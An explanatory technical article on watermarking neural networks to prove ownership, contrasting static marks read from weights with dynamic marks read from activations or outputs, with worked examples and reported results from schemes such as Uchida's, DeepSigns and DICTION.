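# Static and dynamic watermarking of neural networks

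## What is a neural network watermark, and where can it be read?

A neural network watermark is a hidden mark that an owner puts into a network to recognise copies of it later. The technique follows the watermarking of images, sound and video, where a publisher hides a faint signal in a file and later extracts it to show where the file came from. Networks have room for such a signal because they usually contain far more adjustable numbers than their task requires. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, point out that this surplus leaves a lot of freedom in choosing the exact numbers, and a watermark uses that freedom.

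The commercial reason for marking a network is that training one is expensive. It takes large amounts of data, often proprietary, and a great deal of computing and specialist labour. Liu and Xu (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of watermarking techniques for copyright protection and integrity verification*, still give these costs as the reason trained networks need protection. A trained network is stored as a file of numbers. Sangeeth B., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, observe that licences and access controls are harder to enforce for such files than for ordinary software, because people can copy, retrain and pass them on without attribution. Someone without the file can still imitate the network by sending it many inputs and training a new network on its answers.

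A watermark is used after a theft and does not prevent it. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, describes how an owner checks a suspect network for the mark and, if it is there, has grounds for a claim. Boenisch distinguishes recognising a copy from proving ownership to somebody else. A mark with no tie to the owner's identity may be enough for the owner to recognise a copy but of little use in court. Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, therefore derive part of their mark from the owner's digital signature.

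### Weights, activations and loss in a small classifier

A network that recognises handwritten digits can have 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 image, followed by two hidden layers of 512 units each and an output layer of ten units, one for each digit. Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) introduced a watermarking scheme in *DeepSigns* and tried it on a network of this shape, among others.

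Each layer does the same kind of arithmetic, which Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022), in *DICTION*, write as

a = g(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of numbers from the previous layer, W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and g is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The three tables W hold 784 × 512 + 512 × 512 + 512 × 10 = 668,672 weights, which stay the same for every image. The results a are the activations. The hidden layers produce 1,024 of them for each image, and their values differ from one image to the next. The largest of the ten outputs gives the network's answer.

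Training starts from random weights. The training program passes labelled images through the network and computes a loss, a single number that grows with the gap between the outputs and the correct labels. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. There is no unique best result: as Rouhani and colleagues note, many different settings of the weights reach nearly the same accuracy. The owner can therefore steer training towards a setting that recognises digits and also carries a mark. The usual way is to add a term to the loss:

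E = E₀ + λE_wat

E₀ is the original loss, E_wat is small when the mark reads correctly, and λ sets how much the mark counts against the task.

An owner can watermark a finished network by editing its weights directly. Sangeeth B. and colleagues add a small numerical sequence to the weights of one layer, then train the network a little more on the original data to restore any lost accuracy. Li, Wang and Barni claim that owners cannot edit weights directly because the effect on the network's performance would be hard to estimate, and they treat this as a basic difference from marking a photograph. Sangeeth B. and colleagues' method shows that this claim is too strong. Whether the owner adds the mark by direct editing or through training, it enters the network through its weights.

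### One way in, two places to read

Static and dynamic watermarks differ in how the owner reads them. In Li, Wang and Barni's definitions, the owner reads a static watermark directly from the weights, which are fixed and do not depend on the input. A dynamic watermark lies in the network's behaviour on specific inputs, so the owner has to run the network and examine its final outputs or its activations. They add that the owner embeds both kinds by choosing suitable weights.

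To read a static mark in the digit classifier, the owner might multiply the weights between the two hidden layers by a secret matrix and read one bit from the sign of each result, much as Uchida and colleagues did in 2017 with the weights of an image classifier. To read a dynamic mark, the owner might instead feed in abstract pictures that resemble no digit and check whether the network returns the digits chosen beforehand. Or the owner might feed in a secret selection of pictures of zeros, average the activations of a hidden layer, and read bits from the average. In each case, someone has trained the same 668,672 weights to carry the mark as well as to classify digits.

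Bellafqira and Coatrieux put the common structure into a formula for marks that the owner reads from inside the network:

Proj(Ext(M, K₁), K₂) = b

M is the marked network and b is the message. The function Ext uses a secret key K₁ to select features of the network, and Proj uses another key, K₂, to turn those features into bits. For a static mark, Ext returns selected weights. For an activation mark, it runs the network on secret inputs and returns the activations. The rest of the formula can be the same for both kinds of mark, and in practice it nearly is. Uchida's scheme and that of Rouhani and colleagues both multiply the features by a secret random matrix, map the results to the range from 0 to 1, and read any value of at least 0.5 as a 1.

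Rouhani and colleagues had already contrasted "static" weights with "dynamic" activations in 2018, and argued that activations give the owner more flexibility because they depend on both the data and the network. Li, Tondi and Barni (2020), in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, extended "dynamic" to include watermarks in the outputs a few months before the survey appeared. Later work such as *Embedding Watermarks in Diffusion Process for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (2024) makes the same distinction between the weights and the response to inputs.

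### Access and message

Who can read a watermark depends on where it is. A verifier with white-box access has the weights and can therefore compute the activations for any input. A verifier with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Customers usually have only black-box access when a company runs a network on its own servers.

Reading a static mark requires white-box access, because the network's answers to queries don't include its weights. Some dynamic marks also require white-box access. An activation mark, for example, is dynamic because the owner reads it from the network's behaviour, but doing so requires access to the inside of the network. Li, Wang and Barni sum this up by saying that white-box marks can be static or dynamic, while black-box marks can only be dynamic. Anyone who obtains the suspect file can test for every kind of mark, including marks in the outputs,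 which they can check by running the network. If the thief keeps the file and sells answers over the internet, the owner can test only for marks in the outputs.

Watermarks also differ in how much information they carry. A zero-bit watermark can only be detected as present or absent. A multi-bit watermark carries a message of N bits, which could name the owner or the customer who received a particular copy. The term "zero-bit" comes from counting the possible results of detection: a detector that checks for a mark and then reads N bits has 2^N + 1 possible results, which is two when N = 0. Rouhani and colleagues mention that some papers call a zero-bit watermark a 1-bit watermark.

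Examples exist for most combinations. Tartaglione and colleagues (2020) set secretly chosen weights before training, hold them fixed during it, and check for them later. Adi and colleagues (2018) train a network to give abstract images labels that were chosen at random. BlackMarks, a 2019 scheme by Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar, assigns bits to the classes a network predicts, so a series of predictions encodes a message.

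| Kind of mark | White-box reading | Black-box reading | Zero-bit example | Multi-bit example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static (weights) | Yes | No | Tartaglione and colleagues | Uchida and colleagues |
| Dynamic, by activations | Yes | No | None in the 2021 survey | Rouhani and colleagues |
| Dynamic, by outputs | Yes, by running the network | Yes | Adi and colleagues | BlackMarks |

An owner can turn any multi-bit scheme into a zero-bit one, for example by testing for a single agreed message, so the empty cell in the middle row does not reflect a real obstacle. Output marks are mostly zero-bit, which Li, Wang and Barni attribute to the lower expressivity of black-box reading.

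### Four properties and a trade-off

Fidelity is how well the marked network still does its ordinary task. For an image classifier, the measure is the share of test images it gets wrong. In their survey, Li, Wang and Barni reproduce results for the digit classifier above. Its error was 1.46% without a mark and 1.87% with a four-bit activation mark, or about 41 more mistakes in 10,000 images. In the same results, however, the error of a network for small colour photographs fell from 21.53% to 19.3% with a mark. Their general explanation for such cases is that the extra loss term can reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit its training examples too closely.

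Robustness is how well the mark survives changes to the network. People often make such changes without meaning to remove the mark. They fine-tune networks (train them further for a new task) and prune them (set small weights to zero so that the network will run on a cheap device). Capacity is the number of bits that the owner can embed and still read reliably. The bit error rate, the share of bits read wrongly, measures that reliability. A zero-bit mark has no capacity in this sense, so it is evaluated by how often the test misses a real copy and how often it wrongly flags a network that isn't a copy. These two rates have to be judged together because, as Boenisch remarks, a test that always reported theft would catch every copy but also lead to accusations against many honest people.

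Detectability is how easily someone without the secret key can tell that a mark is present. The literature has no standard term for it. Boenisch calls the opposite property "secrecy", while Rouhani and colleagues call it "security", a term that Li, Wang and Barni reserve for resistance to deliberate attack.

Fidelity, robustness and capacity trade off against each other, and Li, Wang and Barni draw them as the corners of a triangle. Suppose the owner of the digit classifier writes a message into the 262,144 weights between the two hidden layers. To make the message robust, the owner spreads each bit over many weights, so that it can still be read if some of them are lost. But as the message grows, its bits have to share the same weights. The owner could raise λ to force all the bits in, but that moves the weights away from values that suit digit recognition, and the error rate is likely to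 rise. Error-correcting codes add redundant bits so that the reader can repair damaged ones, but these take up space that the message could have used.

Detectability is not a corner of this triangle. An older version of the trade-off, for computer programs, did include it.

### Static and dynamic marks in software

Collberg and Thomborson (1999) wrote in *Software Watermarking* that every system for hiding data trades off data rate, stealth and resilience to attack. They also divided watermarks in ordinary programs into static and dynamic ones.

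Their static marks are stored in the program file. Some are plain data. For example, the Netscape browser's file contained the JPEG group's copyright notice as readable text, because the browser included the group's image software. Others are in the code, where the order of interchangeable parts can encode a message. A statement with m branches that work equally well in any order has m! possible orders, so it can hold log₂(m!) bits, or almost 22 bits for ten branches.

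Dynamic marks lie in the state of the running program and appear after a prearranged input. Collberg and Thomborson describe three kinds:

- An Easter egg watermark does something that the user notices at once. Typing "about:mozilla" into Netscape 4.0 brought up a fire-breathing creature.
- A data structure watermark shows nothing on the screen. After the special input, the program's variables hold values that encode the mark, and the owner inspects them with a debugger or a separate extraction routine.
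- An execution trace watermark lies in the sequence of instructions or memory addresses that the program runs through.

They called static watermarks "inherently flawed" because it is easy to rewrite a program without changing what it does. An obfuscator, a tool that makes code hard to understand, can break a copyright notice into fragments and scatter them through the file. Ordinary optimisation tools rearrange code, which destroys a mark that depends on its order. A vendor might add instructions that stop the program if the mark has changed, but Java programs cannot inspect their own code. In languages that allow it, such a check is unusual enough to attract attention.

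They did not think dynamic marks were safe either. Websites already collected Easter eggs, and an attacker who has the right input can use a debugger to find the code that responds to it. Splitting one variable into two can ruin a data structure mark, and many of the rewritings that defeat static marks also destroy marks in execution traces. They claimed only that some dynamic marks are easier to protect against tampering, and they proposed a data structure mark of their own.

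A secret image that triggers a prearranged label in a network resembles an Easter egg in a program, and a mark in a network's activations resembles one in a program's variables. These may be only resemblances, since Li, Wang and Barni do not cite the 1999 paper, and Rouhani and colleagues explain their use of "static" and "dynamic" by how a network runs. The verdict on static marks does not automatically apply to networks either, because it depends on whether someone can rewrite a network's weights as freely as a program's code.

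### Neighbouring terms

Fingerprinting usually means recognising a network by features it already has. However, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) also covers "invasive" fingerprints, which the owner adds, and Collberg and Thomborson used the word for a different mark in every copy sold. Marks on generated content concern where a text or picture came from, not who owns a network. For example, the text watermark Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (August 2026) uses a secret key to settle minor choices between words, so that someone with the key can estimate whether Claude helped write a passage.

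A network that processes images can put a hidden signal into every picture it produces. *EditMark* (2025) classes such marks as "box-free", because reading them requires neither the network's weights nor special inputs, but Li, Wang and Barni count them as dynamic. They describe a case where a copy trained on the marked pictures produced marked pictures itself, which is relevant to ownership.

"Dynamic" has other meanings. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) uses it for a watermark that the owner can update over time. In *DAWN* (2019), a system by Szyller and colleagues, it means that the watermark is added when the model is queried. DAWN leaves the owner's weights unchanged and returns wrong answers to about 0.5% of queries, so a copy trained on those answers also learns the errors. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) reserves the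 heading "dynamic watermarking" for DAWN and a similar system.

The meanings of "static" and "dynamic" can shift even within a single paper. Sangeeth B. and colleagues first count marks in the activations as static, but later list DeepSigns, which marks the activations, among the dynamic methods. Bellafqira and Coatrieux begin with the definitions given above, but later call a mark static if the owner adds it to a trained network and dynamic if it is added during training. Under the later definitions, Uchida's scheme is dynamic even though its mark is in the weights.

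## How is a static watermark written into the weights and read back?

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues described what they believed to be the first watermark for a deep neural network. Many later static schemes are variations on it. The owner first chooses a rule for reading a message from the weights, then trains the network until the rule gives the intended message.

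### Turning a layer into a list

Their network sorts small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. It consists mostly of convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights that the network slides across a picture or the previous layer's output. In their main experiment, the layer that carries the mark has 64 filters, each covering 3 × 3 positions in each of 64 input channels. The layer therefore has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights.

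The order of the filters is arbitrary. Anyone can swap two of them, make the matching swap in the next layer, and get a network that computes exactly the same thing. To keep the message independent of this order, Uchida and colleagues average the weights that sit at the same position in every filter:

w̄_ijk = (1/L) Σ_l W_ijkl

Here i and j give the position within the filter, k the input channel, l the filter, and L the number of filters. The averaging leaves 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 numbers. The owner writes them out in a fixed order as a single list, w.

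The same method works on fully connected layers, the kind in the digit classifier described earlier. Convolutional layers were preferred because people who fine-tune a network often discard the fully connected ones.

### The secret matrix

Next, the owner draws a matrix X with one row for each bit of the message and one column for each entry of w. For a message of 256 bits, X has 256 × 576 = 147,456 entries, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The rule for reading bit j is

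b_j = 1 if Σ_i X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and b_j = 0 otherwise.

The sum is the projection of w onto row j of X. It is positive if w points broadly in the same direction as the row and negative if it points the other way. Nagai, Uchida and colleagues describe X as a secret key in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the journal version of the work.

The rule produces 256 bits from any network with a layer of the right shape, marked or not. On an unmarked network, the bits are close to random. In one of the 2017 experiments, 53.1% of them were wrong. A reading is evidence of a watermark only if it matches a message the owner chose beforehand.

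### Adding the message to the loss

To write the message, the owner adds a term to the training loss, E = E₀ + λE_wat, as described in the previous section. The term has to tell the training program which way to move each weight. The reading rule cannot do that, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point and is flat everywhere else. Uchida and colleagues therefore replace the jump with the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero:

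y_j = σ(Σ_i X_ji w_i), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

They then compare each y_j with the intended bit b_j by means of the cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions:

E_wat = −Σ_j [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)]

If bit j should be 1, the penalty reduces to −log y_j, which is close to zero when y_j is close to 1 and grows without limit as y_j approaches 0. If the bit should be 0, the penalty is close to zero when y_j is close to 0 and grows without limit as y_j approaches 1.

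Differentiating with respect to w gives a simple result:

∂E_wat/∂w = Σ_j (y_j − b_j) X_j

where X_j is row j of the matrix. A training step moves w against this gradient, so it adds a little of each row whose bit should be 1 and subtracts a little of each row whose bit should be 0. Bits that are far from correct contribute most. Since w is a list of averages, the change to each entry passes equally to the 64 weights behind it.

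The formula is that of a perceptron, the simplest kind of trainable classifier, which learns weights from labelled data. As Bellafqira and Coatrieux explain, the rows of X act as the training examples, the message bits as their labels, and w as the classifier's weights. X stays fixed while the training program fits the host network's weights to both this artificial task and the photographs.

### A worked example with four weights

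Suppose that w has four entries and the message has two bits, and ignore the task loss:

- w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.1)
- X₁ = (1, −1, 0.5, 2)
- X₂ = (−1, 2, 1, −1)
- target message: 11

The projections before training are

X₁ · w = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7

X₂ · w = −0.2 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.1

so the message reads 10 and the second bit is wrong. The sigmoid turns the projections into y₁ = 0.668 and y₂ = 0.475. Both bits should be 1, so the gradient is

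(0.668 − 1) X₁ + (0.475 − 1) X₂ = (0.19, −0.72, −0.69, −0.14)

One step of size 0.1 against the gradient gives w ≈ (0.18, −0.03, 0.47, 0.11). The projections are now 0.67 and 0.12, so the decoded message is 11. E_wat falls from 1.15 to 1.05.

The first projection fell from 0.70 to 0.67, although its bit should be 1. It fell because X₁ and X₂ point in largely opposite directions, so a step that helps one bit hurts the other. A second step leaves the first projection at about 0.67 and raises the second to 0.30, and from the third step both rise. Such conflicts are much weaker in a real layer, where two random rows of 576 entries are nearly at right angles. A change along one row hardly affects the projection onto the other, so hundreds of bits can share the same weights.

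Training continues after the message first reads correctly, because the cross-entropy keeps falling as the projections move further from zero. That distance gives each bit a margin against later changes to the weights.

### Why a random matrix?

A simpler key would assign each bit to one entry of w and read the bit from its sign. Uchida and colleagues tried this "direct" key by putting a single 1 in each row of X and zeros elsewhere. They also tried a "diff" key with one 1 and one −1 in each row, so that a bit depends on which of two entries is larger. The results for a 256-bit message were:

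| Key | Test error | E_wat after training |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 8.04% | – |
| Direct | 8.21% | 0.124 |
| Diff | 8.37% | 0.062 |
| Random | 7.97% | 0.00048 |

The differences in test error are small, but the differences in E_wat are large. The E_wat values appear to be averages per bit, not the sum in the formula, because an unmarked network scored only 1.07, whereas a sum over 256 random bits would be about 177 or more. If so, a typical y_j was about 0.88 with the direct key and 0.9995 with the random one. The direct key forces particular entries to take a particular sign, even where the opposite sign would be better for the task. With a random row, training can reach the right sum through tiny changes to all 576 entries. The random key also left the distribution of the weights almost normal, while the other two visibly distorted it.

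In all these experiments, every bit of the message was 1. This makes no difference for the random key, since reversing the signs in a row turns a 1 into a 0 and gives an equally likely row. It may have put the direct key at a disadvantage, because every chosen average had to be positive, whereas a mixed message would have required about half to be negative.

### Why train the mark in?

The owner could instead take a finished network and move w just far enough for the message to read correctly. Uchida and colleagues tested this too. Starting from the trained averages w₀, they minimised

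½‖w − w₀‖² + λE_wat

which keeps the new list close to the old one but takes no account of the photographs. A larger λ gives the message more weight:

| λ | Bits read wrongly | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.1% | 8.04% |
| 1 | 32.4% | 8.52% |
| 10 | 0% | 10.57% |
| 100 | 0% | 13.00% |

In the settings tested, the watermark could be read cleanly only when embedding it added at least 2.5 percentage points of error. The distance ‖w − w₀‖ treats every weight as equally important, though some matter far more to the task, and the rest of the network cannot adapt to the change. Embedding the watermark during training avoids both problems, because the task loss and the extra term shape all the weights together.

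The owner can also add a mark to a network that is already trained. In another experiment, a trained, unmarked network went through a second round of training on the same photographs with the extra term. Its error was 7.70%, against 7.66% for a network that had the second round without a mark. The method also worked when the network's own earlier predictions replaced the correct labels, with an error of 7.75% for the marked version and 7.86% for the unmarked one. A company that distributes other people's networks could therefore add a mark without the labels from the original training.

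Directly pasting on a mark is not hopeless, however. Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues (2022), in *TATTOOED*, add one to the weights with a technique from mobile telephony, in which many callers share a radio band by using different codes. Each message bit b_i is +1 or −1 and has its own secret code c_i, a random list of +1s and −1s as long as the list of chosen weights. The marked weights are

W_marked = W + γCb

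where C has the codes as its columns and γ is small. They try values of γ between 0.0001 and 0.09 and report a negligible effect on performance. To read bit i, the owner computes c_i · (W_marked − W) and takes the sign.

This works because there are so many weights. With R weights, the code for bit i contributes γR to the sum. The P − 1 other bits contribute random amounts that largely cancel, with a typical total of γ√(R(P − 1)). For a million weights and a thousand bits, the signal is about 32 times as strong as the interference. Uchida and colleagues had only 576 averages for 256 bits in their pasting test, so each bit required a far larger change. Pagnotta and colleagues also add an error-correcting code and 200 bits known in advance, which are used to estimate the noise during extraction.

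Sangeeth B. and colleagues, whose method the previous section described, combine pasting with training. They generate the pasted sequence from the logistic map, x_(n+1) = r x_n (1 − x_n), with r = 3.9 and a first value of 0.5. Even a slight change to either number soon produces a completely different sequence, so the two numbers can serve as part of the key. They then train with a tenth of the original learning rate (the size of the training steps).

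### The effect on accuracy in 2017

The main result of the 2017 paper was that a network could carry a message without performing worse at its task. The unmarked network misclassified 8.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images. With a 256-bit message in one of three layers, the error was 7.97%, 7.98% or 7.92%, depending on the layer.

On the 10,000 test images, the marked networks made between 6 and 12 fewer mistakes than the unmarked one. That difference is smaller than the variation expected from chance at this error rate, which is about 27 images. The result is good evidence that the mark did no serious harm, but not that it helped. Details of training can affect the error more than the mark does. When Li, Tondi and Barni trained the same kind of network with a lower initial learning rate, its error without a mark was 8.73%.

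Researchers still read marks from the weights of much larger networks. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026), for instance, describes a watermark for language models. The owner can recover its signature from the weights of the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another.

### Interleaved quantisers

With a single threshold at zero, a projection of −8 has to rise to zero before its bit becomes 1. The further a projection starts on the wrong side of the threshold, the more training has to change the weights. Li, Tondi and Barni keep the list w and the random matrix X but replace the threshold with spread-transform dither modulation, a rule from image watermarking.

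The rule places two sets of points on the number line, each with spacing Δ:

- for bit 0: …, −Δ, 0, Δ, 2Δ, …
- for bit 1: …, −Δ/2, Δ/2, 3Δ/2, …

The reader finds the point nearest to the projection and takes its bit. Each set is a quantiser, a rule for rounding a number to one of a fixed series of values, and the two are interleaved, with the points of one midway between those of the other. Wherever a projection starts, a point for the desired bit is at most Δ/2 away. "Dither modulation" refers to this choice between quantisers. "Spread-transform" means that the reader applies it to a projection, which spreads the bit over many weights, rather than to a single weight.

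For an image, the owner can simply replace the projection with the nearest suitable point. For a network, the owner again has to use training, and the nearest-point rule has the same abrupt jumps as a threshold. They therefore approximate it with a smooth function:

θ(x) = e^(α sin βx) / (1 + e^(α sin βx))

The function θ is the sigmoid of α sin βx. It is above 0.5 where the sine is positive and below 0.5 where it is negative, so the number line divides into intervals of width π/β that alternately decode to 1 and 0. A larger α makes the boundaries sharper, but too large a value makes training unstable. θ replaces σ in the cross-entropy, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

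In the paper's example, a projection of −8 should carry a 1. Moving it to −6 is enough under the new rule, while the threshold rule requires moving it to 0. These numbers fit β = 1, which puts the nearest boundaries at about −6.3 and −9.4. The main experiments use 10 for both α and β, so the intervals are only 0.31 wide and the required moves are even smaller.

They chose β by trying seven values with a 1,024-bit message in the layer of 576 averages. With β = 1, 4.69% of the bits were wrong. With β = 10, no bits were wrong and the test error was 7.63%, the lowest of the seven. With β = 30, almost half the bits were wrong, perhaps because the training steps were too coarse for such narrow intervals. Uchida's rule, with a steeper sigmoid that they tuned in the same way, also gave no wrong bits, but its test error was 8.90%. Since they selected the settings by test error, the 7.63% is probably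 somewhat too low.

The smaller moves leave a smaller margin. With β = 10, no projection can be more than 0.16 from a boundary, whereas under the threshold rule with the ordinary sigmoid, a y_j of 0.9995 means the projection is about 7.6 above zero. The new rule therefore allows a longer message or smaller changes to the weights, but a later change to the weights can more easily move a projection into the neighbouring interval.

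### Weights fixed before training

Tartaglione, Grangetto and colleagues (2021), in *Delving in the loss landscape to embed robust watermarks into neural networks*, write the mark first and fit the rest of the network around it. A secret seed for a random-number generator selects weights from every layer. The owner sets each of them to

w = 2σ(x − 0.5) + μ

where x is one element of the mark, between 0 and 1, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the network's random starting weights (σ here is a number, not the sigmoid function). The marked values therefore lie within one standard deviation of the mean, where many ordinary starting weights also lie.

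The marks were small colour pictures. With μ = 0 and σ = 0.01, a pixel brightness of 0.8 becomes a weight of 2 × 0.01 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.006. To recover the brightness, the owner reverses the formula and gets 0.006 / 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.8. In a network for handwritten digits, a picture of 20 by 30 pixels with three colour channels took up 1,800 weights, about 0.4% of the total.

During training, the program updates all the other weights and leaves the marked ones alone. Nothing obliges a thief to do the same, and ordinary fine-tuning would gradually shift the marked weights. Tartaglione and colleagues therefore try to make the network depend on their exact values:

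1. At each training step, the program makes R copies of the network and adds random noise to the marked weights only.
2. It computes the gradient of the task loss in each noisy copy and averages the results. For weight j, the average is g_j.
3. It updates each unmarked weight by w_j ← w_j − (η ∂L/∂w_j − γg_j), where L is the task loss of the real network, and η and γ set the size of the two effects.

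The term with η lowers the loss of the real network, while the term with γ has the opposite sign and raises the loss of the noisy copies. The trained network therefore does its task well with the marked weights at their current values, but its loss rises steeply if they change. This gives anyone who fine-tunes the network a reason to leave those weights roughly unchanged, even without knowing which ones are marked.

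Making the network sensitive in this way reduced accuracy only slightly. On handwritten digits, the error was 0.78% with R = 0, which means frozen weights with no noisy copies, and between 0.82% and 0.85% with 1 to 16 copies. On CIFAR-10, one network had an error of 7.14% with no copies and 7.29% with four. These comparisons measure only the effect of the added sensitivity, because the networks with R = 0 already carry the mark. The results table includes no unmarked networks trained in the same way.

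Li, Wang and Barni class this as a zero-bit scheme because, although the reading returns a picture, the test only measures its correlation with the picture the owner put in. Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022), in *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, use frozen weights to carry a readable message. They give each bit its own group of secretly chosen weights. The owner sets the group to a secret random sequence x if the bit is 1 and to −x if it is 0. The reader multiplies each weight in the group by the matching entry of x and adds the results. In an unaltered network the sum is exactly Σx² or −Σx², so the reader always recovers the correct bit. They rely on large weights instead of a steep valley, because large weights need more retraining before they change sign.

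### What the reader needs

To read Uchida's mark, the owner needs the suspect network's weights and three pieces of private information: which layer carries the mark, the order in which to list its averages, and the matrix X. Reading a 256-bit mark takes one multiplication of X, a 256 by 576 matrix, by the list of 576 averages.

The message depends on the order of the weights as well as on the matrix. In the four-weight example, the marked list (0.18, −0.03, 0.47, 0.11) decoded to 11. Swapping its first and third entries changes the projections to 0.81 and −0.46, so it decodes to 10. Averaging protects the message only when the filters in the marked layer are reordered. Reordering the filters in the layer before it changes the order of the input channels, and therefore the order of w.

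| Scheme | Where the reader looks | Secret | How the reader obtains the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Filter averages of one layer | X | Sign of each projection |
| Li, Tondi and Barni | Filter averages of one or more layers | X | Interval in which each projection falls |
| Tartaglione and colleagues | Single weights in all layers | Seed that gives their positions | Reverse the formula, compare with the original mark |
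| Tondi and colleagues | Single weights in one or more layers | Their positions and the sequence x | Sign of each group's sum |
| Pagnotta and colleagues | A chosen set of weights | Key that generates the codes | Subtract the original weights, then take the sign for each code |

The scheme of Pagnotta and colleagues is the only one in the table whose reading formula also uses the unmarked network. In image watermarking, a method that needs the original is called non-blind. When a mark is trained in from the start, the weights are created with it and no unmarked original exists. Li, Wang and Barni therefore hold that the distinction between blind and non-blind methods makes no sense for networks, but an owner who adds a mark to finished weights does have an original. The owner has to store it as safely as the key, since anyone who obtains it can subtract it from a marked copy and see what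 the owner added.

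## How is a dynamic watermark written, and what is read?

The owner writes a dynamic mark by training the network, as with most static marks, but the training targets what the network computes for chosen inputs. Marks in the activations are closer to static schemes than marks in the outputs are.

### DeepSigns: a message in average activations

DeepSigns, by Rouhani and colleagues, keeps much of Uchida's method. It also uses a message, a secret random matrix and a cross-entropy penalty, but replaces the list of averaged weights with a list of averaged activations.

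In the digit classifier described earlier, the second hidden layer produces 512 activations for each image. Images of the same digit tend to produce similar activations, so each digit forms a cluster of points in 512-dimensional space. Rouhani and colleagues model these clusters as a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, one for each class. They put the message in the centres of a few chosen clusters.

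The secret key has three parts:

1. The owner picks one or more classes, such as the zeros.
2. From these classes, the owner picks training images to serve as triggers. The experiments used 1% of the training data, which is 600 images for the digit classifier.
3. The owner draws a random matrix A, like Uchida's X, with 512 rows and one column for each of the N bits.

To read the message, the owner runs the triggers of one class through the network, averages their activations to get a list μ, and computes

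G = σ(μA)

where σ is again the sigmoid function and a value above 0.5 gives a 1. With s chosen classes, the owner can read s × N bits.

A hidden layer of three units shows the arithmetic. Suppose that two pictures of zeros produce the activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.4, 0.6), so that μ = (0.8, 0.3, 0.5). If the columns of A are (1, −1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1, −1), the projections are

0.8 − 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75

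−0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.6

The sigmoid turns them into 0.68 and 0.35, and the message reads 10.

To write a message, the owner adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

E = E₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

L₁ = Σ_(i∈T) ‖μ_i − f_i(x)‖² − Σ_(i∈T, j∉T) ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²

L₂ = −Σ_k Σ_j [b_kj ln G_kj + (1 − b_kj) ln(1 − G_kj)]

T is the set of chosen classes, μ_i is the centre of class i, and f_i(x) is the list of activations for an image x of that class. Rouhani and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.01.

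L₂ is Uchida's penalty with cluster centres in place of weights. Training adjusts the centres as well as the weights, and L₂ moves the chosen centres until they give the right bits. The first sum in L₁ pulls the activations towards their centres, which requires the weights to change. Without this sum, the centres could carry the message while the network stayed the same. The sum also tightens the clusters, which makes the later reading more reliable because the owner has to estimate each centre from a limited number of triggers. The second sum has a minus sign, so it pushes the chosen centres away from those of the remaining classes, which helps the network keep the classes apart.

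Uchida's penalty acts directly on the weights of one layer. Activations in the second hidden layer depend on every weight before them, which in the digit classifier is 663,552 of the 668,672 weights. Training can change any of these weights to shift the average activation.

Rouhani and colleagues treat a suspect network as a copy if the bit error rate in any marked layer is zero. An unmarked network gives more or less random bits, so a longer message makes the test stronger. Four random bits all match the message once in 16 attempts on average, so a match is weak evidence, whereas 64 random bits all match about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ attempts.

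### What DICTION changes

Bellafqira and Coatrieux designed DICTION as a generalisation of DeepSigns after finding several problems with it. The main one is that the triggers conflict with the rest of their class. For example, a trigger showing a zero needs activations that fit the message, while thousands of other zeros train the same layer to produce activations that suit classification. Since the triggers make up only 1% of the training data, training tends to favour classification over the watermark.

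They also point out that common choices of the nonlinear function g never return negative values, although the centre that best fits a random message may need some. So when they reproduced DeepSigns, they read the layer's values before applying g.

DICTION replaces both the training images and the random matrix:

| | DeepSigns | DICTION |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Secret training images from chosen classes | Images of random noise |
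| From activations to bits | Fixed random matrix | Small trained network |
| Order of steps | Average the activations, then project | Project each image's activations, then average |
| What the owner stores | Classes, images and matrix | Noise settings, position of the mark and projection network |

Each pixel of a noise image is a random number from a normal distribution. Nobody needs the network to classify noise, so the owner can choose how it responds to these images without disturbing any real class. The owner also doesn't have to store the images, because the mean and standard deviation of the noise are enough to generate new ones. The network therefore has to learn the right response to this kind of noise in general.

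The projection network, P, has three fully connected layers. The owner trains it together with the network that will carry the mark, using the loss

E = E₀ + λ[d(P(a_marked), b) + d(P(a_original), b_r)]

Here a_marked and a_original are the activations that the marked and the original network compute for a noise image, b is the message, b_r is a random message, and d measures the difference between two messages. The term with b trains both the marked network and P so that P turns the marked network's activations into b. The term with b_r trains only P to return something other than b for the original network. Without that term, P could return b for every input.

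Bellafqira and Coatrieux compare this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces samples and another learns to tell them from real ones. The comparison is loose, because the two networks in an adversarial set-up are trained towards opposing goals, whereas here training adjusts both networks to lower the term with b.

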